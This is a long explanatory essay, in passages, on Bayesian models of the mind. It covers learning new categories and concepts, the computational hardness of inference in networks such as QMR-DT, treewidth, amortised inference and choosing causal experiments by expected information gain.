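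With α = 1, the expected number of categories is 5.2 after 100 observations and 7.5 after 1,000, so it grows ever more slowly. The prior doesn't depend on circumstances, so after 999 birds at home, the probability that the next one belongs to a new kind is one in a thousand, even if it is the first bird seen on a trip to Australia. The process also gives "something else" a definite likelihood, as the statistician Barnard demanded of any catch-all, but only because the modeller decides beforehand what features a new category can have.

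Rutar and colleagues believe that nonparametric models cannot yet discover new variables or change the connections between them. This seems too strong, because in 2006 Frank Wood, Thomas Griffiths and Zoubin Ghahramani used a related model, the Indian buffet process, to infer how many hidden causes lay behind a set of observations and which causes affected which observations. Rutar and colleagues also object that nonparametric models change their structure only to predict future observations better, whereas people may want explanations that are informative as well as probable. That is a reasonable question about people, and answering it needs experiments. Smith and colleagues object that nobody knows how a brain would implement these models. By contrast, filling a spare slot requires only that connections strengthen when the neurons at both ends are active together.

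### Learning arcade games

*AXIOM* (2025), by researchers at the company VERSES, describes a program that uses this kind of growth to learn simple arcade games. The program chooses its moves by active inference. Its model of a game has four parts, each with a growing set of components. One part groups pixels into objects, and another sorts the objects into types. A third collects patterns of motion, such as falling and bouncing. The last uses an object's situation and the player's action to predict the object's next pattern of motion and any reward.

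When a new piece of data y arrives, the program looks for the component that predicts it best. In effect, it adds a component if

p(y | best component) < α × p₀(y)

where p₀(y) is the probability of y under an empty component. This is a simplified version of the restaurant process. It makes a definite choice instead of keeping probabilities for both options, and the formula leaves out how many observations each component already has. Every 500 frames the program also looks for components that it can merge.

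The VERSES researchers compared *AXIOM* with two established deep-learning programs, BBF and DreamerV3, on ten games of their own in which coloured shapes move about and sometimes collide. After 10,000 steps, *AXIOM*'s average score was higher than both other programs' scores in six games, equal to the better of the two in two games and lower than both in two. *AXIOM* needed at most 1.6 million parameters, while DreamerV3 needed 420 million.

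In one game the researchers changed the colours of the objects halfway through. The program treated the recoloured objects as new types and had to learn their behaviour again, so its score dipped before recovering. Its mistake was the opposite of the child's mistake about gucks: it used two categories where one would have been enough. The researchers could prevent the dip by preparing the program for a change of colour and having it identify objects by shape alone.

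Much of the model is still fixed in advance. Each part has a maximum number of components. The researchers also specified that the world consists of objects, that each object moves according to one simple linear rule at a time, and that an object's properties include its position, velocity, colour and size. The program assigns types by colour and shape, so it would give the same type to two balls that looked alike but differed in weight, even if it had unused components. The researchers say the main limitation is that they engineered these assumptions and the program did not discover them.

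### Concepts as programs

A learner could go beyond a fixed set of features if it could build new ones. Program-learning models treat concepts as small computer programs that a learner assembles from a few basic operations, or primitives. "Lift", for example, might be CAUSE(x, GO(y, UP)), meaning that x causes y to go up. Someone who already has "cause", "go" and "up" can build "lift" from them, so it doesn't have to be included from the start.

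Piantadosi (2020), in *The Computational Origin of Representation*, tries to manage with just two primitives, K and S:

(K x y) → x

(S x y z) → ((x z) (y z))

K keeps the first of two items and discards the second. S takes three items, x, y and z, gives z to both x and y, then applies the first result to the second. Logicians proved in the twentieth century that combinations of K and S can express any computation.

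Piantadosi's learner observes facts, such as that spring follows winter, and looks for an expression for each symbol so that the facts hold. It might try (K S) for "the next season", K for "winter" and S for "spring". The season after winter is then (K S K), which correctly reduces to S, or spring. But the season after spring is (K S S), which also reduces to S, so spring would follow itself. The learner has to find expressions that work for all four seasons, and it prefers short ones. Piantadosi also constructs "true", "false", "and", "or" and "not" from S and K, which suggests that a mind could learn even elementary logic without starting with those concepts.

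A concept can be hard to find even when the learner's language can express it. There are about five million expressions with ten symbols, each S or K, and nearly two thousand trillion with twenty. Learners can shorten the search by saving useful pieces of program and building later concepts from them, as they do in *A model of conceptual bootstrapping in human cognition*, which uses a similar language.

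*Symbolic metaprogram search improves learning efficiency and explains rule learning in humans* (Rule, Piantadosi and colleagues, 2024) compared program-learning models with 389 people on working out rules that turn one list of numbers into another, from at most eleven examples. One rule turns [1, 3, 9, 7] into [1, 1, 3, 3, 9, 9, 7, 7], and nearly everyone learned it within three examples. Another gives the third, second and first numbers, then always a 4, then the fifth and seventh numbers, so [7, 9, 0, 2, 6, 8, 3, 4, 6] becomes [0, 9, 7, 4, 6, 3]. About half the people who tried that rule never found it. Across 100 rules, people's answers were right 52 per cent of the time, although a guess would almost never be right. Most participants had no programming experience, and those with a lot of it did only slightly better.

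Rule and colleagues' own model, MPL, has ordinary primitives, such as taking the first item of a list, along with operations that rewrite whole programs. To learn the doubling rule, F, it begins by storing the examples as they are. It then rewrites each one so that F deals with the first number and leaves the rest for later:

F[1, 3, 9, 7] = [1, 1] followed by F[3, 9, 7]

F[3, 9, 7] = [3, 3] followed by F[9, 7]

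Another operation compares these lines, keeps what they share and puts variables where they differ. The result is the general rule that F turns any x, followed by a remainder, into [x, x] followed by F of the remainder.

A rival model called Fleet can express all the programs that MPL can, and both use Markov chain Monte Carlo to search for programs with high posterior probability. With 500,000 search steps per trial, both did about as well as people. With 5,000 steps, Fleet learned far fewer rules, while MPL still learned at least 84 per cent as many as before. Even with 20 steps, MPL's performance stayed within the human range. This matters because three quarters of people's responses took less than 30 seconds, enough time for at most 60 steps if each takes half a second.

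The comparison favours MPL somewhat, because Rule and colleagues chose most of the rules to suit its rewriting operations. It still failed every trial on 12 of the 100 rules, and 11 of these required a kind of repetition that none of its operations covered. Those 11 included reversing a list and finding its largest number, which people managed well over half the time. MPL could have expressed these rules with its primitives, but it didn't find them. Its language also never grows, whereas people learn much of their repertoire, as Rule and colleagues acknowledge.

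### Fodor's puzzle

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in 1975 that nobody can learn a new concept by testing hypotheses, because a person testing whether an engine part is a carburettor must already have the concept of a carburettor. Concepts built from other concepts are an exception, but Fodor believed that few everyday words express such concepts. He concluded that most concepts, even that of a carburettor, must be innate.

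Perfors (2012), in *Bayesian Models of Cognition*, replies that Fodor's conclusion is true only in a trivial sense, and compares a learner to an English typewriter with endless paper. The typewriter could produce *The Tempest* but not a poem in Russian. Everything it could type corresponds to the latent hypothesis space, which contains everything the learner could represent. The pages already typed correspond to the explicit hypothesis space, which contains the hypotheses the learner is considering and is the only space where hypotheses can be compared or tested. Learning a concept means moving it from the latent space to the explicit one by manipulating primitives. A learner can therefore acquire the concept of a carburettor without already having it, provided the brain has the primitives to build it.

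Perfors also argues that every learner needs a latent space. If a process could add hypotheses to the space, its rules would define a larger, fixed space of everything it could add. The only alternative is for hypotheses to appear at random, for no reason that science could explain. Rutar and colleagues' ten changes also define a fixed space, which contains every network a learner could reach by applying them repeatedly to some starting network. So the pigeonhole proof counts against a short list of slots, but it does not show that Bayesian learning is impossible in a larger or infinite space.

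This answers Fodor, but it explains less about the woman who heard the stairs creak. She could have thought of cooling timber, so that explanation was in her latent space, but it didn't affect her estimate. A defender of the Bayesian brain can say that search is part of inference, since MPL and Fleet would both approximate Bayesian inference over the whole latent space given enough time. But the two models differed greatly in what they could learn in 5,000 steps, and that difference came from the rewriting operations their designers chose, not from Bayes' rule.

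Astronomers in 1859 had brains much like Einstein's, so general relativity was presumably in their latent space too, but they did not yet have the mathematics of curved space in a usable form. Einstein began learning it in 1912 with help from his friend Marcel Grossmann, a mathematician, and used it to explain Mercury's orbit in 1915.

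## Diagnosing from many symptoms: the cost of inference in a network

Medical textbooks list most diseases and the symptoms each can cause, so diagnosis largely avoids the problem of missing hypotheses. But a patient can have several diseases at once, and there are far too many combinations to check them all.

In the late 1980s, researchers at Stanford began converting Quick Medical Reference (QMR), one of the largest medical expert systems of the time, into a Bayesian network called QMR-DT. According to *Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (1993), the network covers 600 diseases and 4,000 findings, such as symptoms and test results, with 40,000 links between them. Each disease is either present or absent, so there are 2⁶⁰⁰ possible combinations, or about 4 × 10¹⁸⁰. A computer checking a billion billion combinations every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10³⁶ by now.

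Most patients have only a few diseases, so a program could check only small combinations. There are 36 million sets of three diseases and 640 billion sets of five. Jaakkola and Jordan (1999) point out in *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* that this approach has worked for patients with few diseases, but that nothing guarantees that the larger combinations have a negligible probability.

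### Why present symptoms cost more than absent ones

QMR-DT assumes that diseases cause findings independently of one another. Suppose one disease causes a fever with probability 0.8 and another with probability 0.5. A patient with both diseases has no fever only if neither disease causes one, which has probability 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1.

If the patient has no fever, every disease present must have failed to cause one, so the program can lower the probability of each disease separately, without considering combinations. If the patient does have a fever, the diseases are alternative explanations for it, as the cat and the intruder were for the creak. Evidence for one disease then changes the probability of the others, so the program can no longer treat them separately.

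David Heckerman found a way to reduce this cost, which he described in *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* (1989). His method, Quickscore, rewrites the probability of present findings in terms of absent ones. For two findings,

P(both present) = 1 − P(first absent) − P(second absent) + P(both absent)

Each term on the right is easy to calculate because it involves only absent findings. But the number of terms doubles with each present finding, so m present findings need 2^m terms. Nine need 512, which a Macintosh II typically calculated in less than a minute, but only a quarter of the 400 cases in the QMR team's library took 15 minutes or less.

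Jaakkola and Jordan worked on harder cases, taken from conferences at which doctors discuss individual patients. In half of these cases, 36 or more findings were present. If inference takes a minute with nine findings and each additional finding doubles the time, 36 findings take 2²⁷ minutes, or about 255 years. Jaakkola and Jordan estimated an average of 50 years per case on the faster computers of 1999.

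### What NP-hard means

Probably no method can avoid this doubling for networks in general. Computer scientists show why by comparing inference with other problems. They call a method efficient if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. If the time grows with the square of the size, for example, doubling the size quadruples the time. If the time grows as 2^n, where n is the number of variables, adding a single variable doubles it.

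NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which one can check a proposed solution efficiently. The standard example is satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to the variables in a logical formula built from "and", "or" and "not" makes the formula true. Checking one assignment is quick, but n variables have 2^n assignments. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists, an assumption written P ≠ NP. The results below depend on this or similar assumptions.

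Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. Huggins (2013), in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks*, explains that the proof works because a network can encode a logical formula. An example in Kwisthout's *Most Probable Explanations In Bayesian Networks* (2011) uses the formula

not (x₁ or x₂), and not x₃

Each of the three letters becomes a variable that is true with probability 1/2. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a further variable, whose probability table encodes the logical operation using only zeros and ones. The last of these variables, V, is true exactly when the formula is. Only one of the eight assignments makes the formula true, the one in which all three letters are false, so V is true with probability 1/8. If no assignment made the formula true, the probability would be zero. Anyone who could always calculate such probabilities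 efficiently could therefore solve satisfiability efficiently.

### Rough answers are hard too

Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that approximate inference is also NP-hard, so the problem remains NP-hard even if a brain needs only a rough estimate rather than an exact probability like 1/8. According to the textbook chapter *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, this holds for any allowed error below 0.5. That is an extremely weak requirement, since always answering "one half" would never be wrong by more than 0.5.

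Even such poor estimates would be enough to solve the formula. The first step is to estimate the probability that x₁ is true, given that V is true. If the estimate is 0.5 or more, the real probability must be above zero, so at least one solution makes x₁ true. If the estimate is below 0.5, the real probability must be below 1, so at least one solution makes x₁ false. The next step is to fix x₁ at that value and do the same for x₂, and so on. If the formula has a solution, this procedure finds one after only n estimates. If it has none, the final assignment fails when checked.

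A doctor may need only the most probable combination of diseases, not the probabilities themselves. Solomon Shimony proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that finding this combination is NP-hard too. MAP stands for maximum a posteriori, the assignment with the highest posterior probability. The result holds even if every variable has just two values and no more than two arrows going in and two coming out. In 1998 Ashraf Abdelbar and Sandra Hedetniemi proved that it is also NP-hard to find an explanation whose probability is close to the highest.

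### Why approximation does not remove the problem

Many Bayesian cognitive scientists accept that exact inference takes too much computation, but reply that the mind only approximates it. In 2011 Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij objected to this reply in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*. They agree that minds probably use inexact methods, but argue that inexactness alone does not make inference fast, because approximating these problems is generally intractable too.

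Modellers' approximate programs often run quickly and give good answers, so they may find this hard to believe. Kwisthout and colleagues reply that the programs do so only on inputs for which the problem is tractable. Inference is feasible because of this restriction, and a theory that depends on it should state it.

"Approximate" can also mean different things, and Kwisthout and van Rooij distinguish three meanings in *Bridging the Gap between Theory and Practice of Approximate Bayesian Inference*. An approximate diagnosis could be almost as probable as the best one but include entirely different diseases. It could include nearly the same diseases but be much less probable. Or it could come from a method that usually finds the best diagnosis but sometimes fails. It matters which meaning a theory uses, because a treatment based on the first kind of diagnosis could be wrong for every disease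 the patient has.

Kwisthout and van Rooij illustrate the third meaning with a sampling method. A network usually contains variables that nobody observes or wants to explain, such as the state of an organ that the doctor cannot examine. The method picks random values for these variables, finds the best diagnosis given those values, repeats the process and takes a majority vote. If one of two diagnoses wins for 90 per cent of the possible values, five samples pick it 99 per cent of the time. If it wins for only 51 per cent, five samples pick it 52 per cent of the time, and reaching 95 per cent takes about 6,800 samples. The lead can shrink exponentially as a network grows, so the number of samples needed can grow exponentially.

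This matters for the sampling models of human judgement, which assume only a handful of samples. A handful is enough when the unobserved variables rarely affect the answer. Kwisthout and van Rooij prove that their method is efficient when this condition holds, each variable has few values and the network has a suitable structure. Approximation therefore helps, but only in combination with limits on the network.

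### Five results on predictive processing

Predictive processing seems to need less computation, because each level of the brain's hierarchy passes on only the errors in its predictions. The philosopher Andy Clark wrote that a major virtue of the theory is that it makes the Bayesian brain computationally tractable. Blokpoel, Kwisthout and van Rooij (2012), in *When Can Predictive Brains be Truly Bayesian?*, replied that tractability depends on the models the brain uses, which the theory does not specify.

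In 2020 Kwisthout and van Rooij examined each step separately. They treated one level of the hierarchy as a Bayesian network with variables for hypotheses, variables for predictions and others in between. Their five results apply whether the brain computes whole probability distributions or only the most probable values.

| Step | Cost | Hard even if |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the level below | NP-hard | There is one yes-or-no hypothesis and one yes-or-no prediction |
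| Calculate the prediction error and its size | Efficient | – |
| Change the hypothesis to fit the error | NP-hard | There is one yes-or-no hypothesis and one yes-or-no prediction |
| Change the model's probabilities | NP-hard | Only one probability can change |
| Make a new observation or act on the world | NP-hard | There is only one variable to observe or act on |

Comparing the prediction with the observation is the only easy step. One version of the third step ignores priors and looks for the hypothesis that minimises the error. This version remains hard however small the error already is.

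Even one yes-or-no hypothesis and one yes-or-no prediction can be hard to connect, because the variables between them can encode an arbitrarily complicated formula. Suppose the hypothesis is that there is an intruder and the prediction is that the stairs will creak. Whether they creak might depend on 100 yes-or-no facts about the house, such as which boards are loose and which nails have rusted. To predict the creak, the brain must average over all the possible combinations of these facts, of which there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

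The proofs cover unrestricted models. Blokpoel and colleagues point out that in simple models, with many independent variables, a quick rule can give the Bayesian answer. In complicated ones it can get stuck. Suppose a patient's two symptoms come either from two common diseases, A and B, or from one rare disease, C, which is more probable than A and B together. A program that adds or removes one disease at a time may never get from A and B to C. Dropping A or B leaves a symptom unexplained, and adding C gives the patient three diseases when C alone would explain both symptoms. Nobody knows whether inference can be both quick and Bayesian for a range of models between these extremes.

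### Treewidth

The most important structural property is treewidth, which measures how far a network is from being a simple chain or tree. To find it, we link any two variables that have arrows to the same third variable, ignore the directions of the arrows, and then group the variables into overlapping clusters. Each linked pair must share a cluster, and the clusters must form a tree in which all the clusters containing a given variable are connected. The treewidth is one less than the size of the largest cluster, using the grouping that makes that cluster as small as possible.

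In the network of the woman who hears a creak, the intruder and the cat both have arrows to the creak, so these three variables form one cluster. The intruder and the garden light form another. The largest cluster has three members, so the treewidth is 2. Kwisthout's overview works through a network of seven variables about brain tumours. Its five clusters have two or three members each, so its treewidth is also 2.

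Low treewidth helps because a program can work on one cluster at a time and pass on only what the next cluster needs. In the tumour network, six variables have two values and one has three, which makes 2⁶ × 3 = 192 joint states, but its clusters have only 4 + 6 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 34 between them. The saving grows quickly with size. For prediction and for updating hypotheses, Kwisthout and van Rooij's 2020 paper gives a running time that grows no faster than

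c^|Hyp| × c^t × n

Here c is the largest number of values a variable can take, |Hyp| is the number of hypothesis variables, t is the treewidth and n is the total number of variables. (For prediction, the number of prediction variables replaces |Hyp|.) With yes-or-no variables, five hypotheses, a treewidth of 4 and 100 variables in all, this comes to

2⁵ × 2⁴ × 100 = 51,200

steps, ignoring a constant factor, compared with about 10³⁰ combinations of 100 yes-or-no variables. Doubling the number of variables merely doubles the number of steps. But if the treewidth were 50 instead of 4, there would be about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ steps.

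Exact inference in QMR-DT is computationally infeasible for many cases. Jaakkola and Jordan found that, for half of the conference cases, the largest group of mutually linked variables had more than 151 members, and so over 10⁴⁵ joint states. Medical knowledge is densely connected because most findings can have many causes.

The number of hypotheses matters as well as the treewidth. Kwisthout's overview reports that finding the best values for some variables while averaging over others remains NP-hard even in networks without loops. There is an exception when one explanation is much more probable than the rest. If its probability is p, and the brain wants only this explanation, c^|Hyp| in the formula can give way to

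c^(log p / log(1 − p))

For yes-or-no variables, this factor is about 1 when p is 0.9, 2 when p is 0.5, and nearly 4 million when p is 0.1. A case with an obvious diagnosis can therefore take little computation even if there are many possible diseases.

Probably no other feature of a network's structure can replace low treewidth in making inference efficient. Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag prove in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* that, under a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, a method that accepts any probabilities can be efficient only if treewidth is small. Chandrasekaran and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a different assumption in *Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models*.

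Limiting the probabilities in a network can make approximate inference efficient. In *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, Dagum and Luby (1997) traced the hardness of approximation to networks with probabilities arbitrarily close to zero. Huggins describes their solution as a randomised method that is efficient as long as no variable's probabilities change too drastically with the values of its causes. The network built from a logical formula breaks this condition because its tables contain only zeros and ones. A noisy world might therefore be easier to reason about than one with strict rules. But much everyday knowledge is close to strict (a dead battery stops a car from starting almost every time), so this restriction cannot cover everything a brain has to model.

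### Choosing well without calculating the posterior

A brain needs good decisions more than accurate posteriors, so the objection would be much weaker if good decisions were easier to find than accurate posteriors. The economist Yi Liu studied whether they are in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026). Liu's decision maker knows the possible states of the world, the available actions, the payoffs and the process that turns the state into a signal, but has no table of likelihoods. Similarly, a doctor might know how a test works without knowing how often a sick patient would produce this particular result.

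Liu proves that no efficient method makes the best choice for every such process, unless one action is best in every state and the signal does not matter. Settling for a good choice helps less than one would expect. Suppose the payoffs are these:

| | Patient is ill | Patient is well |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 10 | 6 |
| Do not treat | 2 | 10 |

A doctor who ignores the test and always treats will get at least 60 per cent of the best possible payoff. By Liu's theorem, no efficient deterministic method can guarantee more than 60 per cent after every result of every possible test. This is true even for tests with only two possible results, since one of the results can be very hard to interpret.

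A doctor might accept some bad decisions if the average were good. If 30 per cent of patients are ill, never treating scores 2 for each ill patient and 10 for each healthy one, an average of 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 7.6 out of a possible 10. No efficient method can guarantee more than 76 per cent of a perfect Bayesian's average score on every possible test, even if it can use randomness and is allowed some chance of failing.

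One important exception is a test with a limited number of possible results. The doctor can simulate it many times for ill patients and for well ones, count how often each result occurs and choose accordingly. With enough simulations, this gets arbitrarily close to the Bayesian average, with an arbitrarily small risk of failure. The number of simulations needed grows in proportion to the number of possible results. It also grows with the target, so aiming for 99 per cent of the Bayesian payoff instead of 90 takes about 100 times as many.

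This gives some theoretical support to models of the mind based on sampling, but it is little help to a doctor with many findings to consider. Thirty yes-or-no findings can combine in over a billion ways, and most of those combinations would never occur in a realistic number of simulations.

### Are the hard cases rare?

An NP-hardness proof concerns the worst cases, and Liu stresses that it does not mean that every case is difficult. Animals do not have to solve logical formulas encoded as networks. Jaakkola and Jordan add that exact and approximate inference need not be equally hard in practice, even though both are NP-hard. Engineers cannot solve many equations about solids and fluids exactly, but their approximations work well for large classes of problems. Jaakkola and Jordan's variational method for QMR-DT is also an approximation, and it relies on the tendency of sums over many variables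 to be predictable.

This is a reasonable reply to anyone who thinks the proofs alone refute the Bayesian brain. But the conference cases that would each have taken 50 years came from real patients, so exact inference can take too long outside artificial examples too. If the approximations work on such patients, something about medicine must make them work, and a Bayesian theory of diagnosis should identify it.

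The best answer would link the amount of computation an inference needs to how difficult people find it. Quickscore does not seem a good model of doctors in this respect, because its computation doubles with every symptom, whereas an additional telling symptom often makes a diagnosis easier for a person. The formula for cases with an obvious best explanation fits better. Kwisthout mentions a similar, testable prediction from a Bayesian model of how observers infer someone's goals. The inference should be hard when the person pursues many goals at once, unless one combination of goals is clearly the most probable.

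### Does the brain use only simple networks?

Perhaps evolution and learning have given the brain only networks of low treewidth. Kwisthout and van Rooij offer an indirect argument for this. Programs that learn networks from data do better when their designers limit the treewidth, because the limit stops them from fitting chance patterns in the sample. People also seem to avoid fitting chance patterns, so the networks in their brains may have a similar limit. This is plausible, but nobody has measured the treewidth of a network in the brain, and it is not yet clear how to do so.

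A simple network also misrepresents a complex world. Causes in medicine are densely connected, so a doctor whose mental network had a treewidth of 4 would have to leave out many real connections. Inference in that network could be exact and fast, but the model would be false, and the doctor could grow more confident in a wrong diagnosis. The behavioural claim would then hold only where the missing connections don't matter. Models of this kind would still have the merit of making specific predictions, since people should err most on the cases that depend on those connections.

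The restriction is easier to believe for early vision than for reasoning about diseases or other people's intentions. Blokpoel and colleagues likewise argue that simple causal models might make predictive processing tractable, but would probably limit it to basic forms of perception and thought, while its supporters want it to cover the whole mind.

### Learned shortcuts

Alternatively, the brain may do most of the computation in advance. A learner with a generative model can easily run it forwards, choosing diseases at random and simulating their symptoms. It can then train a neural network to guess the diseases from the symptoms. After training, each diagnosis takes a single quick pass through the network. Researchers call this amortised inference, because it spreads the computation needed for training over many later uses.

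Such a network can learn Bayesian answers without applying Bayes' rule. Suppose it sees sequences of tosses from many coins, each with a different chance of heads, and has to predict the next toss. If every chance from 0 to 1 is equally common, the prediction with the smallest average error after 60 heads in 100 tosses is a 61/102 probability of heads, which is the posterior mean for a learner with an even prior. A flexible enough network will move towards that answer by reducing its errors. In 2023 Marcel Binz and colleagues made the general case for building models of the mind this way. They call the approach meta-learning, because the network learns from many tasks how to learn a new one. They argued that it can approximate optimal Bayesian learning even where exact inference is intractable or nobody can write down the likelihood.

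Van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, consider a cruder version of this reply, in which evolution or development has stored the answer to every possible question. They agree that this would avoid the problem, but find it implausible because people can deal with an unlimited range of new situations. QMR-DT alone allows 2⁴⁰⁰⁰ patterns of findings. A trained network does not store answers one by one, so it can respond sensibly to a pattern that was not in its training data. But a network of manageable size that was accurate for every question about every model would itself be an efficient method of inference. A slightly stronger assumption than P ≠ NP rules out such a method, so some of the network's answers must be poor.

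The theory becomes useful if it can predict which errors people will make. In 2020 Ishita Dasgupta and colleagues proposed that people learn a shortcut of limited size, which is most accurate on the questions they meet most often. People will then underuse base rates if the evidence has usually been the better guide, and underuse the evidence if base rates have been. The researchers were able to push participants towards either error by changing the mix of problems they practised on. This is a promising explanation of why people neglect base rates in some tasks and give too little weight to new evidence in others.

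This reply seems the strongest, because it accepts that inference takes a lot of computation and makes a prediction about the resulting errors. But it changes the Bayesian brain hypothesis. A trained network need not contain a separate prior or likelihood when it answers a question, so its success supports the behavioural claim more than the inference claim. A generative model could still have a role in training. Without one, a brain would need to learn from many cases in which it eventually found out the right answer, and doctors often don't find out whether they were right.

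### Can "as if" avoid the cost?

The last reply is that the brain need not perform these calculations. The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford compare people with birds, which fly without knowing any aerodynamics. On this view, a Bayesian model explains why behaviour succeeds, and only the scientist has to do the difficult mathematics. Van Rooij and colleagues examine five possible meanings of the claim that people behave "as if" they performed the calculations.

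The brain might get the answer by some physical process other than computation. People have claimed that soap films and folding proteins solve NP-hard problems quickly, but these claims have not survived scrutiny. Or the computation might be unconscious and look nothing like a statistician's. The hardness results would still apply, because they cover every algorithm, including those that run on networks of neurons. Or the brain might have worked out the answers beforehand, which is the stored-answers proposal.

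The remaining readings are that the brain uses a heuristic or an approximation. An approximation that has to stay within a fixed distance of the Bayesian answer is usually intractable too. An approximation without that limit is a heuristic, and its predictions of behaviour will differ from the Bayesian model's on infinitely many inputs. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that the heuristic's output better describes what the person does, and that scientists should revise the Bayesian model to match it.

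That conclusion is a little too strict. An idealised model can explain a great deal if its errors are small in the cases that matter, as when physicists treat planets as points. But physicists can say how large the error is and when it will become serious, whereas Bayesian modellers who appeal to "as if" usually can't. The hardness results mean that their error may have no useful limit.

Van Rooij and colleagues propose a version of "as if" that avoids the difficulty. People might match the Bayesian answer over a normal range of problems and depart from it elsewhere, much as a bird can fly in ordinary weather but not in every possible wind. The modeller has to state the range, prove that inference within it is tractable and check that people's everyday problems fall inside it. To find the limits of the range, experimenters could teach people two sets of imaginary diseases and symptoms with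 the same number of variables but different treewidths. If people depend on low treewidth, then as both sets grow, their diagnoses should stay close to the Bayesian answer in the low-treewidth set and drift away from it in the other.

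## Finding causes by experiment: the cost of choosing what to test

The builders of QMR-DT specified which diseases cause which symptoms, so a doctor who consults it doesn't have to discover those links. Someone with an unfamiliar machine has to work out what causes what. They can act on the machine and see what happens, which is usually better evidence than watching it, but they must decide which action to try. Bayesian theory defines the most informative action exactly, but calculating it can be hard.

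### The light and the dog

A motion-sensing light in a garden sometimes comes on at night, and the dog sometimes barks. The light may wake the dog, the dog may set off the light, or the two may be unrelated. Noticing both at once suggests a link but not its direction. Switching the light on by hand is more useful, because if the dog then barks, it can't have set off the light. This kind of action is called an intervention. In a causal diagram, it fixes a variable and removes every arrow leading into it, but leaves the arrows leading out.

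To compare possible interventions, the learner needs a measure of uncertainty. The usual one is entropy:

H(G) = Σ P(g) × log₂(1/P(g))

The sum runs over all the causal graphs g that the learner considers, and the unit is the bit. Three equally probable graphs have an entropy of log₂ 3, or 1.585 bits. The expected information gain of an action a is the average amount by which its outcome y will reduce this entropy:

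EIG(a) = H(G) − Σ P(y | a) × H(G | a, y)

Dennis Lindley, the statistician who dismissed the catch-all as a red herring, proposed judging experiments this way in 1956.

Suppose that the light and the dog each become active by chance with probability 0.1, and that an active cause triggers its effect with probability 0.8. If the light wakes the dog, switching it on makes the dog bark with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2, or 0.82. Under the other two graphs the probability is 0.1. Overall, then, the dog barks with probability 0.34. A bark raises the probability that the light wakes the dog from 33 to 80 per cent and leaves 0.910 bits of entropy. Silence lowers it to 9 per cent and leaves 1.349 bits. The expected information gain is

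1.585 − (0.34 × 0.910 + 0.66 × 1.349) = 0.385 bits

Looking at the garden once without touching anything has an expected gain of 0.050 bits, so switching on the light is expected to gain nearly eight times as much.

Suppose there is also a baby. The learner is sure that the light wakes the dog and that the dog wakes the baby, but thinks it's equally likely that the light also wakes the baby directly or that it doesn't. Switching on the light will probably wake both the dog and the baby in either case, so the learner gains only 0.11 bits of information. Switching it on while a bone keeps the dog quiet gives the learner 0.42 bits. People often fail to think of this better experiment, which holds the middle variable (the dog) fixed.

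### From 25 graphs to a billion

Any two variables can have an arrow one way, an arrow the other way or no arrow. Three variables make three pairs and so 27 combinations. Two of these are loops, which causal Bayesian networks do not allow, so 25 graphs remain. For n variables the number is

a(n) = Σ (−1)^(k−1) × C(n, k) × 2^(k(n−k)) × a(n−k)

where k runs from 1 to n, C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k variables from n, and a(0) = 1. The formula picks k variables that have no causes and lets each of them have an arrow, or not, to each of the others. The alternating signs correct for counting the same graph more than once.

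| Variables | Possible graphs | Likelihoods needed to score every single-variable intervention |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25 | 600 |
| 4 | 543 | 34,752 |
| 5 | 29,281 | 4.7 million |
| 6 | 3,781,503 | 1.5 billion |
| 7 | 1,138,779,265 | 1.0 trillion |

The last column assumes yes-or-no variables and links of known strength. The learner can fix any one of the n variables on or off, and the others then have 2^(n−1) possible outcomes, which makes n × 2^n outcomes across all the experiments. Each outcome needs a likelihood under every graph. A learner could save these likelihoods and reuse them after each test, but with seven variables there would be a trillion to store. The column leaves out experiments that fix two variables, like the one with the bone. If the learner may fix any combination of variables, the total for seven rises to about 19 trillion.

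A program can search for a good graph without listing every possible graph, but David Chickering's results show limits on what such a search can guarantee. In 1996 he proved that finding the graph with the highest score on a set of data is NP-hard for a standard Bayesian score, even if no variable may have more than two direct causes. (Efficient methods exist when the limit is one.) In 2004 Chickering, David Heckerman and Christopher Meek showed that unlimited data would not remove the difficulty. If there may be hidden variables, the problem is still NP-hard when each variable can have up to three direct causes, even for a learner who can look up any probability in the true distribution.

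Those proofs concern learning from observation, and experiments can make the problem much easier. In the mid-2000s Frederick Eberhardt, Clark Glymour and Richard Scheines showed that n − 1 experiments on single variables are enough to identify any graph of n variables, if there are no hidden common causes and the learner repeats each experiment often enough to detect every dependence. For seven variables that means six experiments, which the learner can plan without calculating information gain. In *Formalizing Neurath's Ship*, Bramley, Dayan and colleagues (2016) found that when all graphs are equally probable, the most informative test at every noise level they studied was to turn on one variable and watch the rest. Calculating information gain becomes valuable later, when a few graphs remain and the learner has only a few tests left. A brain might do quite well by following a simple routine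 at first and thinking harder near the end.

### Testing to confirm

Early evidence suggested that people choose tests for the information they provide. Steyvers, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Inferring causal networks from observations and interventions*, asked people to work out which aliens could read which other aliens' minds, first by watching and then by planting a thought in one of them. Their model of people's choices calculated information gain over only two graphs, the one a person currently favoured and one with no links.

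Coenen, Rehder and Gureckis (2014), in *Decisions to intervene on causal systems are adaptively selected*, set information gain against positive testing, the habit of trying whatever should produce the most effects if a hypothesis is true. They scored an intervention on component a by

PTS(a) = the largest value, over the graphs considered, of (links downstream of a) / (all links)

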